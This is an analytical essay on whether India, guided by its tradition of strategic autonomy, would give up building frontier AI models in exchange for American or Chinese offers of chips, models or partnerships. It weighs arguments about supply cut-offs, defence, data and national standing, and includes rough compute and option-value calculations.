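# India's strategic autonomy between American and Chinese AI offers

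## Strategic autonomy and what forgoing frontier AI would mean

India has about 1.4 billion people, nuclear weapons, one of the world's largest software workforces and no treaty allies. It relies on American companies for most of its advanced computing technology, and it has an unsettled border with China. The United States and China produce almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would slow or cap frontier development, but such limits fail if other capable states carry on. Many of those states (Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany) already rely on an American promise of defence, which gives the United States something to bargain with. India is the largest of these states without one. Could any alliance, partnership or access deal persuade India to forgo developing frontier AI, or will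 it insist on having its own frontier models?

### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, using a very large body of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. For language models, a common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same compute. But large training runs need chips and electricity in quantities that outsiders can partly observe, which makes a FLOP threshold a convenient limit.

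The wording of such a limit would matter a good deal to India. Under a fixed ceiling of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, Indian developers could improve their models only through better methods, whatever the leaders did. A promise to stay two years behind the leaders would let Indian models grow every year, so India would give up much less.

After training a model, a developer can keep its parameters, also called weights, on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet for as long as the developer and its government allow. Or the developer can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download this open-weight model, run it and adapt it without asking again. Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones. In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics cites a lag of five to twelve months on benchmarks.

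Forgoing frontier AI means not building it. A country that trains no frontier model can still rent one from an American company or run a Chinese model that is a few months behind, but foreigners could withdraw any frontier model it uses.

### From non-alignment to strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's policy of keeping the freedom to decide for itself by working with several powers and binding itself to none. It grew out of non-alignment, the refusal to join either bloc in the Cold War. Jawaharlal Nehru announced the idea before India's independence, in his first broadcast as head of the interim government on 7 September 1946. He promised a country that would be "not merely a satellite of another nation" and would keep away from groups of powers aligned against one another, according to the Associated Press account in The Sunday Star, *Nehru vows to spurn satellite role for independent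 India* (1946).

India's strategic autonomy was never as pure in practice as the term suggests. In a 2019 lecture, S. Jaishankar, foreign minister since that year, divided the history of Indian foreign policy into six phases (official text in Consulate General of India, Vladivostok, *External Affairs Minister's speech at the 4th Ramnath Goenka Lecture*, 2019). The first, "optimistic non-alignment", ended with India's defeat by China in 1962, and in 1964 India concluded a now little-remembered defence agreement with the United States.

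India's treaty with the Soviet Union, signed on 9 August 1971, stretched non-alignment much further. India was heading for war with Pakistan over what became Bangladesh, while the United States was reconciling with China, Pakistan's friend. According to a retrospective in The Tribune, an Indian daily, the United States encouraged China to act militarily if India moved against Pakistan, so India needed Soviet backing even if the treaty superficially breached non-alignment.

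The 1971 *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* with the Soviet Union is the nearest India has come to an alliance with a superpower. In Article IX of the text in "The World and Japan" Database, each party promised to give no help to a third party at war with the other. If either was attacked or threatened, the two would consult at once and take "appropriate effective measures", but neither promised to fight. According to *Soviet-Indian Friendship Treaty, 1971-1984*, India insisted on adding this provision to the Soviet draft. The study's account draws on the columnist G.K. Reddy's view that the first half, the promise not to help the other's enemies, was meant to stop Moscow from placating Pakistan. In return, India agreed not to join any military alliance directed against the Soviet Union or accept any obligation incompatible with the treaty, for twenty years and then for renewable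 five-year terms.

Swaran Singh, the foreign minister who signed the treaty, told parliament the same day that it "strengthens our policy of non-alignment", and pointed to Article IV, in which Moscow declared its respect for that policy. Samar Guha, a member of the lower house, called the treaty one of the most important events since independence, said India had never entered into one like it, and asked for the House to consider it (Lok Sabha, 1971). The government agreed to a discussion the next day.

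The treaty limited whom India could side with. Its only provision on what India could build was Article II, a shared declaration in favour of ending the arms race and of general disarmament, which imposed no duty about any particular weapon. The episode is good evidence that a threatened India will trade away some of its diplomatic options for protection, but poor evidence that it would trade away a capability such as frontier AI.

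The later history, if anything, suggests the opposite. In the same lecture, Jaishankar said that the collapse of the Soviet Union turned Indian policy towards "safeguarding strategic autonomy", above all by keeping open the option of nuclear weapons. India had stayed out of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to renounce such weapons, and it tested them in 1998. So in the foreign minister's account, strategic autonomy took shape as India defended its option to have a technology that the leading powers wanted it to do without.

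### What Indian officials mean by it now

India's strategic autonomy today looks more like partnering with many countries than abstaining from partnerships. *India's Freedom to Engage*, published by NatStrat, an Indian centre for strategic studies, lists the United States as the partner for semiconductors and maritime surveillance, France for the joint development of weapons, and Russia for energy and defence needs. It adds that, as a rule, no single foreign partner should dominate any critical field, and exceptions should be few and temporary. That rule is hard to keep with frontier AI, because the only choices are the United States and China, and India distrusts China.

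Jaishankar has lately seemed pleased that other countries are coming round to strategic autonomy. In New York in September 2026, he said that Washington, dealing at once with China, Russia, Ukraine and Europe, "was doing what India had practised", according to Webindia123's *US now practising strategic autonomy that India long championed* (2026). He had defined the idea most plainly a year earlier, when he asked an audience in Delhi to name a country with which India should join up and "put our future in their hands". He said he could think of none and described his interest as "maintaining my freedom of choice", according to The Tribune's *India's strategic autonomy key to safeguarding national interest* (2025).

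S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the information technology ministry, has applied the term "strategic autonomy" to AI more directly than any other official. In August 2026 he said he preferred it to "sovereign", the usual word for AI that a country controls itself. Business Standard's *'Strategic autonomy' in AI key, avoid reliance on single-source* reports that he wants India to draw on many sources without depending too much on any of them, and to hold a significant place in some part of the supply chain so that "you can't be taken for granted". By this definition, India could leave the training of the largest models to others and still count as autonomous, provided it made something they needed.

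D.B. Venkatesh Varma (2026), a former ambassador to Russia and to the Conference on Disarmament, complains in *Four Dimensions of Strategic Autonomy* that officials use the term "strategic autonomy" to blur a decision or to avoid a hard one. He proposes narrowing it to the "will and capacity to think and act independently on matters of war and peace". His test is whether a dependence has become a vulnerability that would keep India from using force when it chose to. He says this could happen with aircraft engines, space surveillance, cloud services and shared data centres, and warns of military equipment with a foreign "kill switch".

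Much of the disagreement about India and frontier AI reflects the difference between Krishnan's and Varma's views. If advanced models are mostly a commercial input, a diversified supply is enough. But if they come to determine how well a country detects an attack, breaks into a network or plans a campaign, a rented model fails Varma's test, however good the contract. Jaishankar has leaned towards the commercial view, though he does not control whether frontier models will stay widely available. In a December 2026 speech, he contrasted today's widely diffused technologies with the nuclear, space and defence technologies that once dominated such discussions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Emphasizes Role of Indian Diplomacy in Pervasive Tech Era*.

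Some people outside government have tried to get round the problem by redefining the goal. Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, considers autonomy an illusion in a technology this interconnected. She wants "strategic agency" instead, the ability to make choices that others have to take seriously (summarised in IANS, 2026, *India Urged to Build Strategic AI Agency, Not Just Autonomy*). *Strategic interdependence*, a Hindustan Times opinion article of February 2026, argues that self-reliance in AI should mean a guaranteed ability to reach and shape the best technology, more than the ability to build an Indian language model. That argument depends mostly on the guarantee, but the article also wants India to do frontier research jointly with France, Japan and Singapore, because a country without such research is exposed to export controls.

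### Three grades of forgoing

A government can forgo frontier AI by policy, by contract, or by a binding renunciation. People who ask whether India "would give up" frontier AI often mean different degrees of commitment.

Policy is the mildest way to forgo frontier AI. A government decides that its money is better spent elsewhere, makes no promise never to build, and can reverse the decision in the next budget. India has partly taken this course. Mohan's *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar* reports that in the December speech Jaishankar described the country's present focus as AI diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, and said that each country would find its own niche. But he did not rule anything out. Hindustan Times' *Chips, AI, and factories* records that weeks earlier he had called for larger domestic capacity in AI and semiconductors and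 described such capacity as among "the building blocks of a foreign policy". The government also pays for computing power under its IndiaAI Mission, which had more than 38,000 graphics processors (the chips on which developers train models) by early 2026, according to IANS. Choosing a niche does not limit India's freedom of choice at first, but it may later if skills and hardware fall so far behind that India can no longer reverse the decision.

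Under a contract, India would accept a condition in exchange for something it wants. For example, an American export licence might let an Indian data centre buy the newest chips on condition that nobody there trains a model using more than a stated number of FLOP. India could leave the deal, but it would lose the chips.

India's imports of Russian oil offer a recent parallel. In February 2026 President Trump lifted a 25 per cent penalty tariff on Indian goods in an executive order that accompanied an interim trade agreement. The order stated that India had "committed to stop directly or indirectly importing" Russian oil and warned of punitive action if it did not. Asked in Munich whether this undermined strategic autonomy, Jaishankar said that India was "very much wedded" to it and that oil companies made their own decisions based on cost and risk. The foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said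 that diverse suppliers bring security, but did not say whether the imports would stop. The Indian Express' *S Jaishankar at Munich Security Conference* reports these events and statements. Three months later, Varma concluded that India had given in to pressure.

The oil case suggests that India can accept a condition as long as it does not have to admit to it. That would be harder with AI. Traders can track oil tankers, but a training run happens inside a building, so a supplier that cared about the condition would want reports or inspections. Those would make it hard for ministers to avoid acknowledging the condition.

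A binding renunciation goes furthest. India would commit by treaty not to train models above a threshold, declare its large stocks of chips, and admit inspectors to check compliance. To leave, it would have to withdraw formally in front of every other party. This is the only grade that would satisfy an agreement whose members fear a rival's secret progress. It is also the one that Jaishankar's definition most plainly excludes, because India would give up the freedom to choose later. Reconciling the two would require showing that the treaty gave India more choices than it took away. The promise would also have to be worth something to the other side, which would have little reason to offer much in return if India could not train a frontier model anyway.

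### The American and Chinese offers

The United States offers chips, cloud services, access to the leading closed models, and a place in Pax Silica, the group it leads on chip and AI supply chains, which India joined in February 2026. Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, welcomes this as relief from earlier American limits on India's purchases of advanced processors. But in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, Desai also fears a "subcontractor trap", in which India supplies data, talent and customers while the West keeps control of design and fabrication. India would then have no frontier AI of its own, even though nobody had asked it to give anything up.

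China offers open-weight models, which Indian companies can download and run on their own machines. It also offers membership of WAICO, an AI cooperation organisation it launched in Shanghai in 2026. Indian companies can use the models without a treaty or a minister's signature, which suits a government that would rather not be seen dealing with Beijing on technology. Mohan notes that Jaishankar did not mention China's advances in his December speech.

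No government is publicly known to have asked India to renounce frontier AI, and neither offer, as its sponsors describe it, includes such a term. Any such request would probably follow an understanding between Washington and Beijing, and Indian officials have mixed feelings about those. Jaishankar said in October 2026 that relations between the two should be neither too hot nor "too good" (Open Magazine, *Jaishankar’s ‘Goldilocks’ Pitch*, 2026). While they compete, each has a reason to court India, but if they agreed on a limit, India would have to negotiate with both at once.

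## The case that India will insist on its own models

India developed its own nuclear weapons and space programme, and some of the people who shaped its AI policy expect it to treat AI the same way. Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, called AI "as strategic as atomic energy or space technology" and said that every country wants a sovereign version (Saritha Rai, *India's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces funding, infra hurdles*, Bloomberg, June 2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, has insisted that India "should not remain dependent on anybody for our strategic requirements" (*No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*, NDTV).

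This view gained force on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The next day Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian business-software company Zoho, wrote that technology was "the ultimate weapon" and that national sovereignty and security now centred on it (Financial Express' *US limits Claude access* (2026)). Within ten days Bernstein, a brokerage, called AI "the next fighter jet" and warned that India could not build its future on "borrowed models". Its analysts expect politics to decide who gets advanced AI, as it did with nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to the news agency IANS' *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026).

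People who hold this view make four arguments: a foreign supplier can cut off access to its models, India needs AI to defend itself against China and Pakistan, foreign firms grow rich on Indian data, and a country of 1.4 billion people will not accept second-rank status. Some of these arguments support building a frontier model, while others support only a domestic model that is secure and good enough. India could therefore agree to forgo frontier models as part of an agreement on restraint and still keep an adequate model of its own.

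### Supply that a foreign government can cut off

Well before June, Indian officials were worried about losing access. Krishnan, of the information technology ministry, told NDTV in February that many people had at first advised India to use open-source models and concentrate on applications rather than build a model of its own. He called this "fairly sound advice". The government dropped it after consulting experts, partly because it did not want to find that "somebody else holds the kill switch".

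India has already seen a foreign technology company cut off an Indian customer. In 2025 Microsoft, citing sanctions, blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with Russian backing, from accessing its own data on Microsoft's servers. Singh called the episode "a reality check". One of Rai's sources estimates that about a third of Indian government systems run on foreign clouds. Ganesh Gopalan, chief executive of the Indian developer Gnani AI, points out that keeping the servers in India determines only where the data is stored, and that the foreign company can still turn off the model (Hussain, in *'SovereignAI now applies to both nations & businesses'*).

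The danger is real, but India can remove it without a frontier model. Nayara needed an Indian cloud. A hospital or tax office needs a model that will still run next month, and an open-weight model on its own machines would meet that need. Vembu recommended smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, and asked, "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, the columnist Rajeev Srinivasan (2026) also wants India to own enough of each layer of the technology that no decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley can shut down an Indian hospital or court system. He thinks India can do this without winning the model race.

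Bernstein's analysts go further, fearing that Indian firms will have to work with models "one or two generations" behind those available to American and Chinese competitors. An adequate domestic model would not close that gap, so their fear is a reason to build at the frontier. Yet the brokerage recommends specialised models for healthcare, industry and defence, trained on proprietary data. That may be good business, but a medical model would not help an Indian software firm whose American rival has a better coding tool.

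The main reply to the fear of losing access to foreign models is that an Indian model would run on foreign chips anyway. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology, told parliament in August 2026 that India's computing system "draws on globally sourced GPUs", or graphics processors (Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*). This dependence is a much bigger problem for a frontier programme than for a modest one. Installed chips keep working after an export ban, so India could run and improve a mid-sized model for years, but a frontier developer has to keep buying the newest chips in huge numbers. Vembu put the cost of competing at the frontier at more than $100 billion and said India could not get all the processors even if it had the money. Prokerala's *US AI export restrictions show technology is ultimate weapon* (2026)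 reports that he favours cheaper lines of research instead. A government that mainly feared being cut off would therefore have good reason not to build frontier models, at least until it had another source of chips.

### Defence against China and Pakistan

In November 2026 an official told reporters that the government might ask critical departments, in Delhi and the states, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The armed forces are already developing language models for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and the government has asked them to consider using models from the IndiaAI Mission. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* also quotes the official describing the aim as "enough technological capability to use these models in crucial sectors".

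The Mission's latest releases, which Krishnan recommended for air-gapped use, are modest models. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the rough estimate in the previous section, training took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute for that section's 100-billion-parameter example. A small model that Indian engineers control completely may well be the right choice for a command network, where officers worry more about leaks and hidden faults than about a few extra points on a benchmark.

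Still, security is the strongest argument for a frontier model, because some tasks require India to keep up with its opponents' models. A model that translates intercepted messages well today will still do so next year, but a defender using last year's model might not find a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker does. Anthropic reportedly held back the model behind Fable 5 at first because it was too powerful for general release, and gave only selected cybersecurity and technology companies early access. China trains frontier models of its own, and Pakistan could run Chinese ones. The standard India's cyber defence must meet will therefore rise whenever those models improve.

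The argument that India can use the best American models instead of building its own is weaker for defence than for a hospital. Washington withdrew this kind of access in June, and few Indian commanders would want a Chinese model guarding their networks against China. The official in Business Standard's account said some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading frontier models, but he cited no benchmark. Even if the figure is right, the remaining gap may be enough for an attack to succeed.

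This argument implies that India must match the best Chinese model. Oddly, officials ask for Indian models inside secure systems but stop short of saying this.

### Who profits from Indian data

Vivek Raghavan is a co-founder of Sarvam, the best-known Indian model developer. In November 2026 he told an audience in Bengaluru that India was "exporting data" and "importing intelligence", much as it once exported cotton and imported textiles, and risked becoming a "digital colony". He did not share the common pride in India being the largest user of ChatGPT (Financial Express' *India must build AI, not rent it* (2026)). Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, compares the danger to the East India Company. According to Rai, India produces nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has less than 5 per cent of its AI computing power, which helps to explain the resentment.

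Krishnan made the official version of this complaint in October. Proprietary models, he said, carry a risk that data will leave the country and that the models will learn "at the cost of our data". His remedy was "a judicious mix", and Financial Express describes a turn towards open-source and open-weight models, which Indian organisations can run without sending data abroad, whoever trained them. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* discusses Sarvam's plan to run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers after it had received government help to build Indian ones. Customers' data can then stay in India, but the country gains less experience in training models.

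Indian developers have a commercial reason to train their own models, since foreign ones are weaker in Indian languages. These models don't need to be very large. Gopalan claims that Gnani's 30-billion-parameter model beats both Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model and many older foreign models on a benchmark of Indian languages. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it fits the market he describes, in which customers care about accuracy relative to cost.

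On this argument, India would need a frontier model of its own only if most of the profit from AI went to the few firms that train the best ones. Vaishnaw is betting that it will not. Language models "will become a commodity", he said at Davos in January, and "the real value will be in the use cases" (Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026)). Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, similarly told Rai that India "can't and won't out-OpenAI OpenAI" and should look for whatever becomes scarce as intelligence gets cheaper, such as energy, manufacturing, privileged data and the ability to put AI to work at scale. The June directive weakened Vaishnaw's case somewhat, because buyers can get a commodity from another seller, and nobody offered India a substitute for Mythos 5 on the same terms. He still looks right about models a few months behind the best, which several developers publish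 openly.

### Refusing second rank

At the same Davos meeting, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, placed India in a second group of AI economies. Vaishnaw publicly replied that India was "clearly in the first", citing Stanford's ranking of India as third in the world for AI penetration, preparedness and talent (Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*). On 12 June, the day of the American directive, Krishnan similarly said that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature" (The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026)).

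Of all the arguments, the refusal to be second would most clearly require a frontier model if taken literally, but Krishnan and Vaishnaw both claimed first rank by measures on which India already does well. Krishnan did so while launching a video generator with 14 billion parameters, whose developer boasted mostly of its low cost. Vaishnaw, in the same session where he rejected second rank, said that "ROI doesn't come from creating a very large model" and that models of 20 or 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of the work (NE Herald's *'Second group? no chance'*).

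The best reply to the argument from standing is that a government can satisfy national pride by choosing what to compete in. India's space programme, which Singh used as a comparison, has won great prestige by reaching the Moon and Mars at a fraction of what Western missions cost. But choosing a flattering measure is much harder when a treaty divides countries into those that may build frontier models and those that may not. Indian ministers who accept trailing the leaders might still refuse to sign such a treaty, as their predecessors refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

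### "Sovereign" and "frontier" in official language

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed meaning in India. In December 2026, experts in New Delhi were still working out how to define and measure it so that it could guide policy and procurement (IANS, *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India*, 2026). "Frontier" is easier to define. *India's Sovereign AI Push* (Krishnanand, 2026) reserves the term for models with hundreds of billions to more than a trillion parameters, and puts India's larger models in a middle class of roughly 30 to 100 billion.

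Officials distinguish between having Indian models and building very large ones more carefully than the headlines do. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Vaishnaw called the model layer the place "where sovereignty comes in". He then said that "very large models will continue to push the frontier" while smaller ones could handle more than 90 per cent of uses (*Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026)). Krishnan told NDTV that India's models "need not necessarily be very large", and in his August remarks on strategic autonomy he asked for "some capacity domestically" (Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026)). The model proposals that the government supports are consistent with these statements. Eight of the 20 are for small language models, and the largest model launched by August was Sarvam's, with 105 billion parameters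 (Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*).

The June directive did not change this language much. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reported at the time that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Anil Antony, a spokesman for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, wrote in a personal capacity that India could not assume unrestricted access to critical technologies, but he described its models as "not about replicating existing systems" (Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI, and India's role in the future of high technology*). The loudest call for a larger effort came from the investor Mohandas Pai, who proposed a fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, nearly five times what the IndiaAI Mission has for five years.

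No published statement by Vaishnaw, Krishnan or Singh appears to commit India to matching the best American or Chinese models. Two plans come close. BharatGen, a fully government-funded model developer, intends to build a trillion-parameter model. Sarvam said in August that it would release one within six months, and Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, expects it to be globally competitive. But *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), notes that the top American and Chinese models are larger still. Training compute also depends on more than parameter count, and building one large model would not commit either developer to keeping up with the leaders afterwards.

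India will very probably insist on training and running some models of its own, and would reject any deal that forbade this. A limit set well above those models would interfere with little that the government has said it wants, but India might still not sign one. Officials have said that India does not need the largest models now, but none has offered to promise that it will never build one. Officials have also changed their minds before. Krishnan thought the advice to build no models at all seemed sound until he considered who could cut off India's access to foreign ones.

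## The case that India does not need frontier models

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, wants India to leave the largest language models to others. "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM," he told an audience in Bengaluru in 2024, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*. He wants India to become the world's "AI use-case capital" instead, and he repeated this in August 2026, two months after the June directive. He said Western companies concentrate on models, chips and data centres, but infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised" and the value moves to applications, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). India already has public digital systems for identity and payments, so a voice service in Indian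 languages could reach hundreds of millions of farmers, patients and pupils.

The government has never fully adopted this view. In January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications (Samdub 2025, *India as the “AI Use Case Capital of the World”*). The government's economists are closer to Nilekani's view. In the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, they favour building models for particular sectors over chasing the frontier. India is short of capital, power and water, and export restrictions make the most advanced chips hard to get. Small models need much less of each. Many run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so a hospital or an army unit can keep its data on its own machines.

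The economists support this with a simulation of Indian data-centre operators over 40 quarters. In the baseline, demand for capacity grows by 24 per cent a year and India accounts for 4 per cent of world demand for GPUs. Operators first struggle to raise money, then spend most of the decade waiting for chips. When the economists make finance easier and let demand grow by 32 per cent, operators start waiting for chips sooner. The economists call the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, and the result partly follows from their assumption that access to GPUs depends on chance and involves a minimum wait. Still, it is a fair warning that public money alone would not get India a frontier-scale cluster.

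The June directive made this view harder to defend, but Shah and Raman (2026) did so within ten days in *Govt's AI strategy problem*. They point out that India's software exporters became world leaders using Western technology, despite American controls on supercomputers and encryption, and they expect Indian firms to manage without the newest models too. Raman's company analyses millions of court orders and has to use older and open models because the best ones cost too much at that scale. This is good evidence about analysing court orders in bulk, but weaker evidence about work where a model's quality matters more than its price.

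Vaishnaw's claim that small models can do 95 per cent of AI work has a similar weakness. Business Standard reports the figure as the share of uses that such models could serve, and News On AIR (2026) as the share of work they already handle. Neither report gives a basis for it. Even if the figure is right, the other 5 per cent may include some of the most valuable work, such as finding flaws in software or designing drugs.

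### What to own and what to rent

A government that does not build frontier models still has to decide which parts of the AI supply chain to control. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes deciding this separately for chips, cloud services, data, models and applications. A state might run foreign models on its own computers for sensitive work, as Canada plans to, or adapt foreign models to local languages and laws. Trying to own the whole supply chain could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and produce worse systems years late.

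In most cases, whether India should own or rent a technology depends on how soon a cut-off would stop an essential service and whether another supplier could step in. It makes sense to own a technology when losing it would quickly cause harm and no substitute exists, and to rent when several sellers compete. Chips are harder because India has no good substitute for American ones and cannot yet make its own. The best it can do is buy early and keep spares.

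Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the problem in mathematical form. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data, computing power, models and norms (how well systems reflect local languages and values). Each extra rupee raises a score by less than the one before. For data, the score is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is spending and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The government should spend on each until the last rupee adds equally to a weighted total. It also chooses its openness to foreign technology, O, which brings a benefit of g ln(1 + kO) and an exposure cost of pO. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the government's sensitivity to risk, the best choice is

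O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A shock like the June directive raises λ or p, so India should become less open, though it should close itself off only if the risk is very large.

The formula is useful for dividing a budget, but it has two faults here. Because the total is a weighted sum, good data can offset missing chips in the score, even though data could not replace chips during an embargo. The formula also covers only one period, so a country that builds no AI models this year gets the same score whether or not it has promised never to build one.

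*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compares India with the United Arab Emirates. It concludes that full sovereignty is out of reach for even the most capable middle powers, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means building up some sectors at home and working with partners on the rest. Its main example is a February 2026 agreement under which the Emirati group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras will set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. The project uses Emirati money and American chips, but Indian rules will govern the machine and its data will stay in the country.

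An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so such a machine, running at a third of its rated speed, could train the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section's example in about four weeks. But as Joshi notes, all of the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs also came from American firms, and the G42 agreement adds a new investor but not a new source of chips. Her two cases show that a country can set its own rules for foreign equipment, but not what happens when the supplier refuses to send more.

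### A health service on an Indian-hosted model

An Indian state could use Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, running in a local data centre, to answer rural patients' questions in their own language and book their appointments. Sarvam's models already do this kind of work over WhatsApp, according to Joshi. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up 105 gigabytes, which fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

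The model uses only 9 billion of its parameters for each token, according to a Sarvam post that Krishnanand reproduces. At roughly two operations per active parameter, each token takes 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Ten million consultations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would take 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so about 42 GPUs would be enough. Even if busy hours, backups and waste raised that number tenfold, the service would need only about 1 per cent of the Mission's GPUs.

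The state should own the patient records and a copy of the weights, because losing either would stop the service. It should also own a set of test questions in each language, with answers that Indian doctors have checked. It could then test a replacement model quickly, without taking the seller's word for its quality. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, sees this kind of evaluation as the place where India can exert authority over models it did not build. Sovereignty, she writes, "can mean choosing between them on terms India has set". The Indian state is one of the largest buyers of AI, so it could refuse any model that failed the tests. But good tests are scarce. She cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which only 16 per cent used rigorous methods to compare models, and many Indian languages have no test data.

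The state can rent the servers from an Indian company and send the hardest questions to an American frontier model with the patients' names removed. If the US government ended that access, doctors would have to take those questions themselves, but the rest of the service would continue. An OpenAI model in the same data centre would not give that protection, since OpenAI could still withdraw it. Even the Sarvam version relies on WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta, so the service also needs an ordinary telephone line.

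This reasoning works for health, tax and most other public services, but not for cyber defence, where the defender needs a model as good as the attacker's. Shah and Raman reply that India buys most of its weapons anyway (its Tejas fighter has an American engine) and should develop defence technology with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. That is sensible for drones, but none of these partners has a model as good as the leading American and Chinese ones.

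### Not building and promising never to build

If Nilekani and the economists are right, India should not build frontier models now, but that does not mean it should promise never to build them. A government that chooses not to build can change its mind if a supplier cuts it off, if it learns from a war that it needs a better model, or if training becomes much cheaper. A binding promise would remove that option, which may be quite valuable even to a government that does not expect to use it.

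India may be right not to build a frontier model now, but it should not give up the option of building one later without getting something in return. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a frontier programme would cost $100 billion today. There is a one-in-ten chance that India will badly need its own frontier model within a decade, in which case the model would be worth $500 billion. The expected benefit of building now is $50 billion, which is less than the cost, so India should not build. But suppose India could wait and build for $150 billion only if the need arose. It would then come out $350 billion ahead in one case out of ten, so the option is worth $35 billion.

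More generally, the option is worth

q(B − C) − U,

where q is the chance of needing the model, B the benefit in that case, C the cost of building it then, and U the cost of keeping up the ability to build. If C rises above B, the gap has become too wide to be worth closing and the option is worthless. If U exceeds q(B − C), the option costs more to keep than it is worth. In either case India would lose nothing by renouncing frontier models, except perhaps pride.

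Indian officials seem to value the option. In September 2026, when leading AI companies were calling for slower frontier development, the information technology ministry said India had no reason to pause AI research because it was not at the frontier, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. The ministry was answering a call for a general slowdown, so its answer does not prove that India would reject a pause limited to frontier models. Such a pause might affect India little, since most Indian models would fall well below any likely limit. Even Vembu, who thinks the frontier is too expensive for India, argued in the same debate that the country should keep its strategic options open.

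It is much less clear how long the option will last. Sinha (2026), in *Getting to the AI frontier*, argues that once chips, energy and researchers gather in one place, the advantage compounds. Kapoor and Saad reply to the government's economists that India's late start, which was supposed to let it learn from others' mistakes, now limits what it can develop. Both points suggest that C is rising. The option is also of little use in a crisis that lasts five months if building takes five years. However, Indian developers can start from published models and methods, so their costs need not rise as fast as the leaders' spending.

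Keeping the option open also takes practice at training models. In Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech*, a writer with 50 years' experience in semiconductors argues that no country can leapfrog a technology it has never mastered. He notes that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models surprised the industry in 2025, had mastered large-scale training before it found ways to cut costs. The Economic Survey 2025-26 makes a milder version of this point. It describes much of the skill of training models as "underground knowledge" that people learn only by doing it, and expects India's current model-building to yield some.

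On this view, India's modest models have value beyond the services they run, because training them keeps a team in practice. The IndiaAI Mission costs a little over $1 billion over five years, far less than the $35 billion in the example. But engineers who have trained a 105-billion-parameter model still have a lot to learn before they could manage a frontier run, so India may be spending too little to preserve the option of training a frontier model.

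If a treaty capped AI development in every country, the leaders would stop pulling away, which would keep down the cost of catching up. India would also be less likely to need a frontier model, because its rivals' models would not be getting much better. A government that trusted the treaty might therefore see little loss in giving up the option to build one, but if it suspected China of cheating, it would want that option more than ever.

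### Dependence that deepens with use

Sinha, a former minister, objects that the longer India relies on foreign models, the harder it becomes to stop. A hospital that builds on one company's model writes software for it, trains staff to use it and connects it to the hospital's records. Leaving gets more expensive every year, so the supplier can raise its prices. Sinha expects the owners of frontier models to take a disproportionate share of the profits. He wants India to have "credible near-frontier capability" so that it can bargain with them. This does not require matching the leaders, so he might accept a limit that kept India somewhat behind them.

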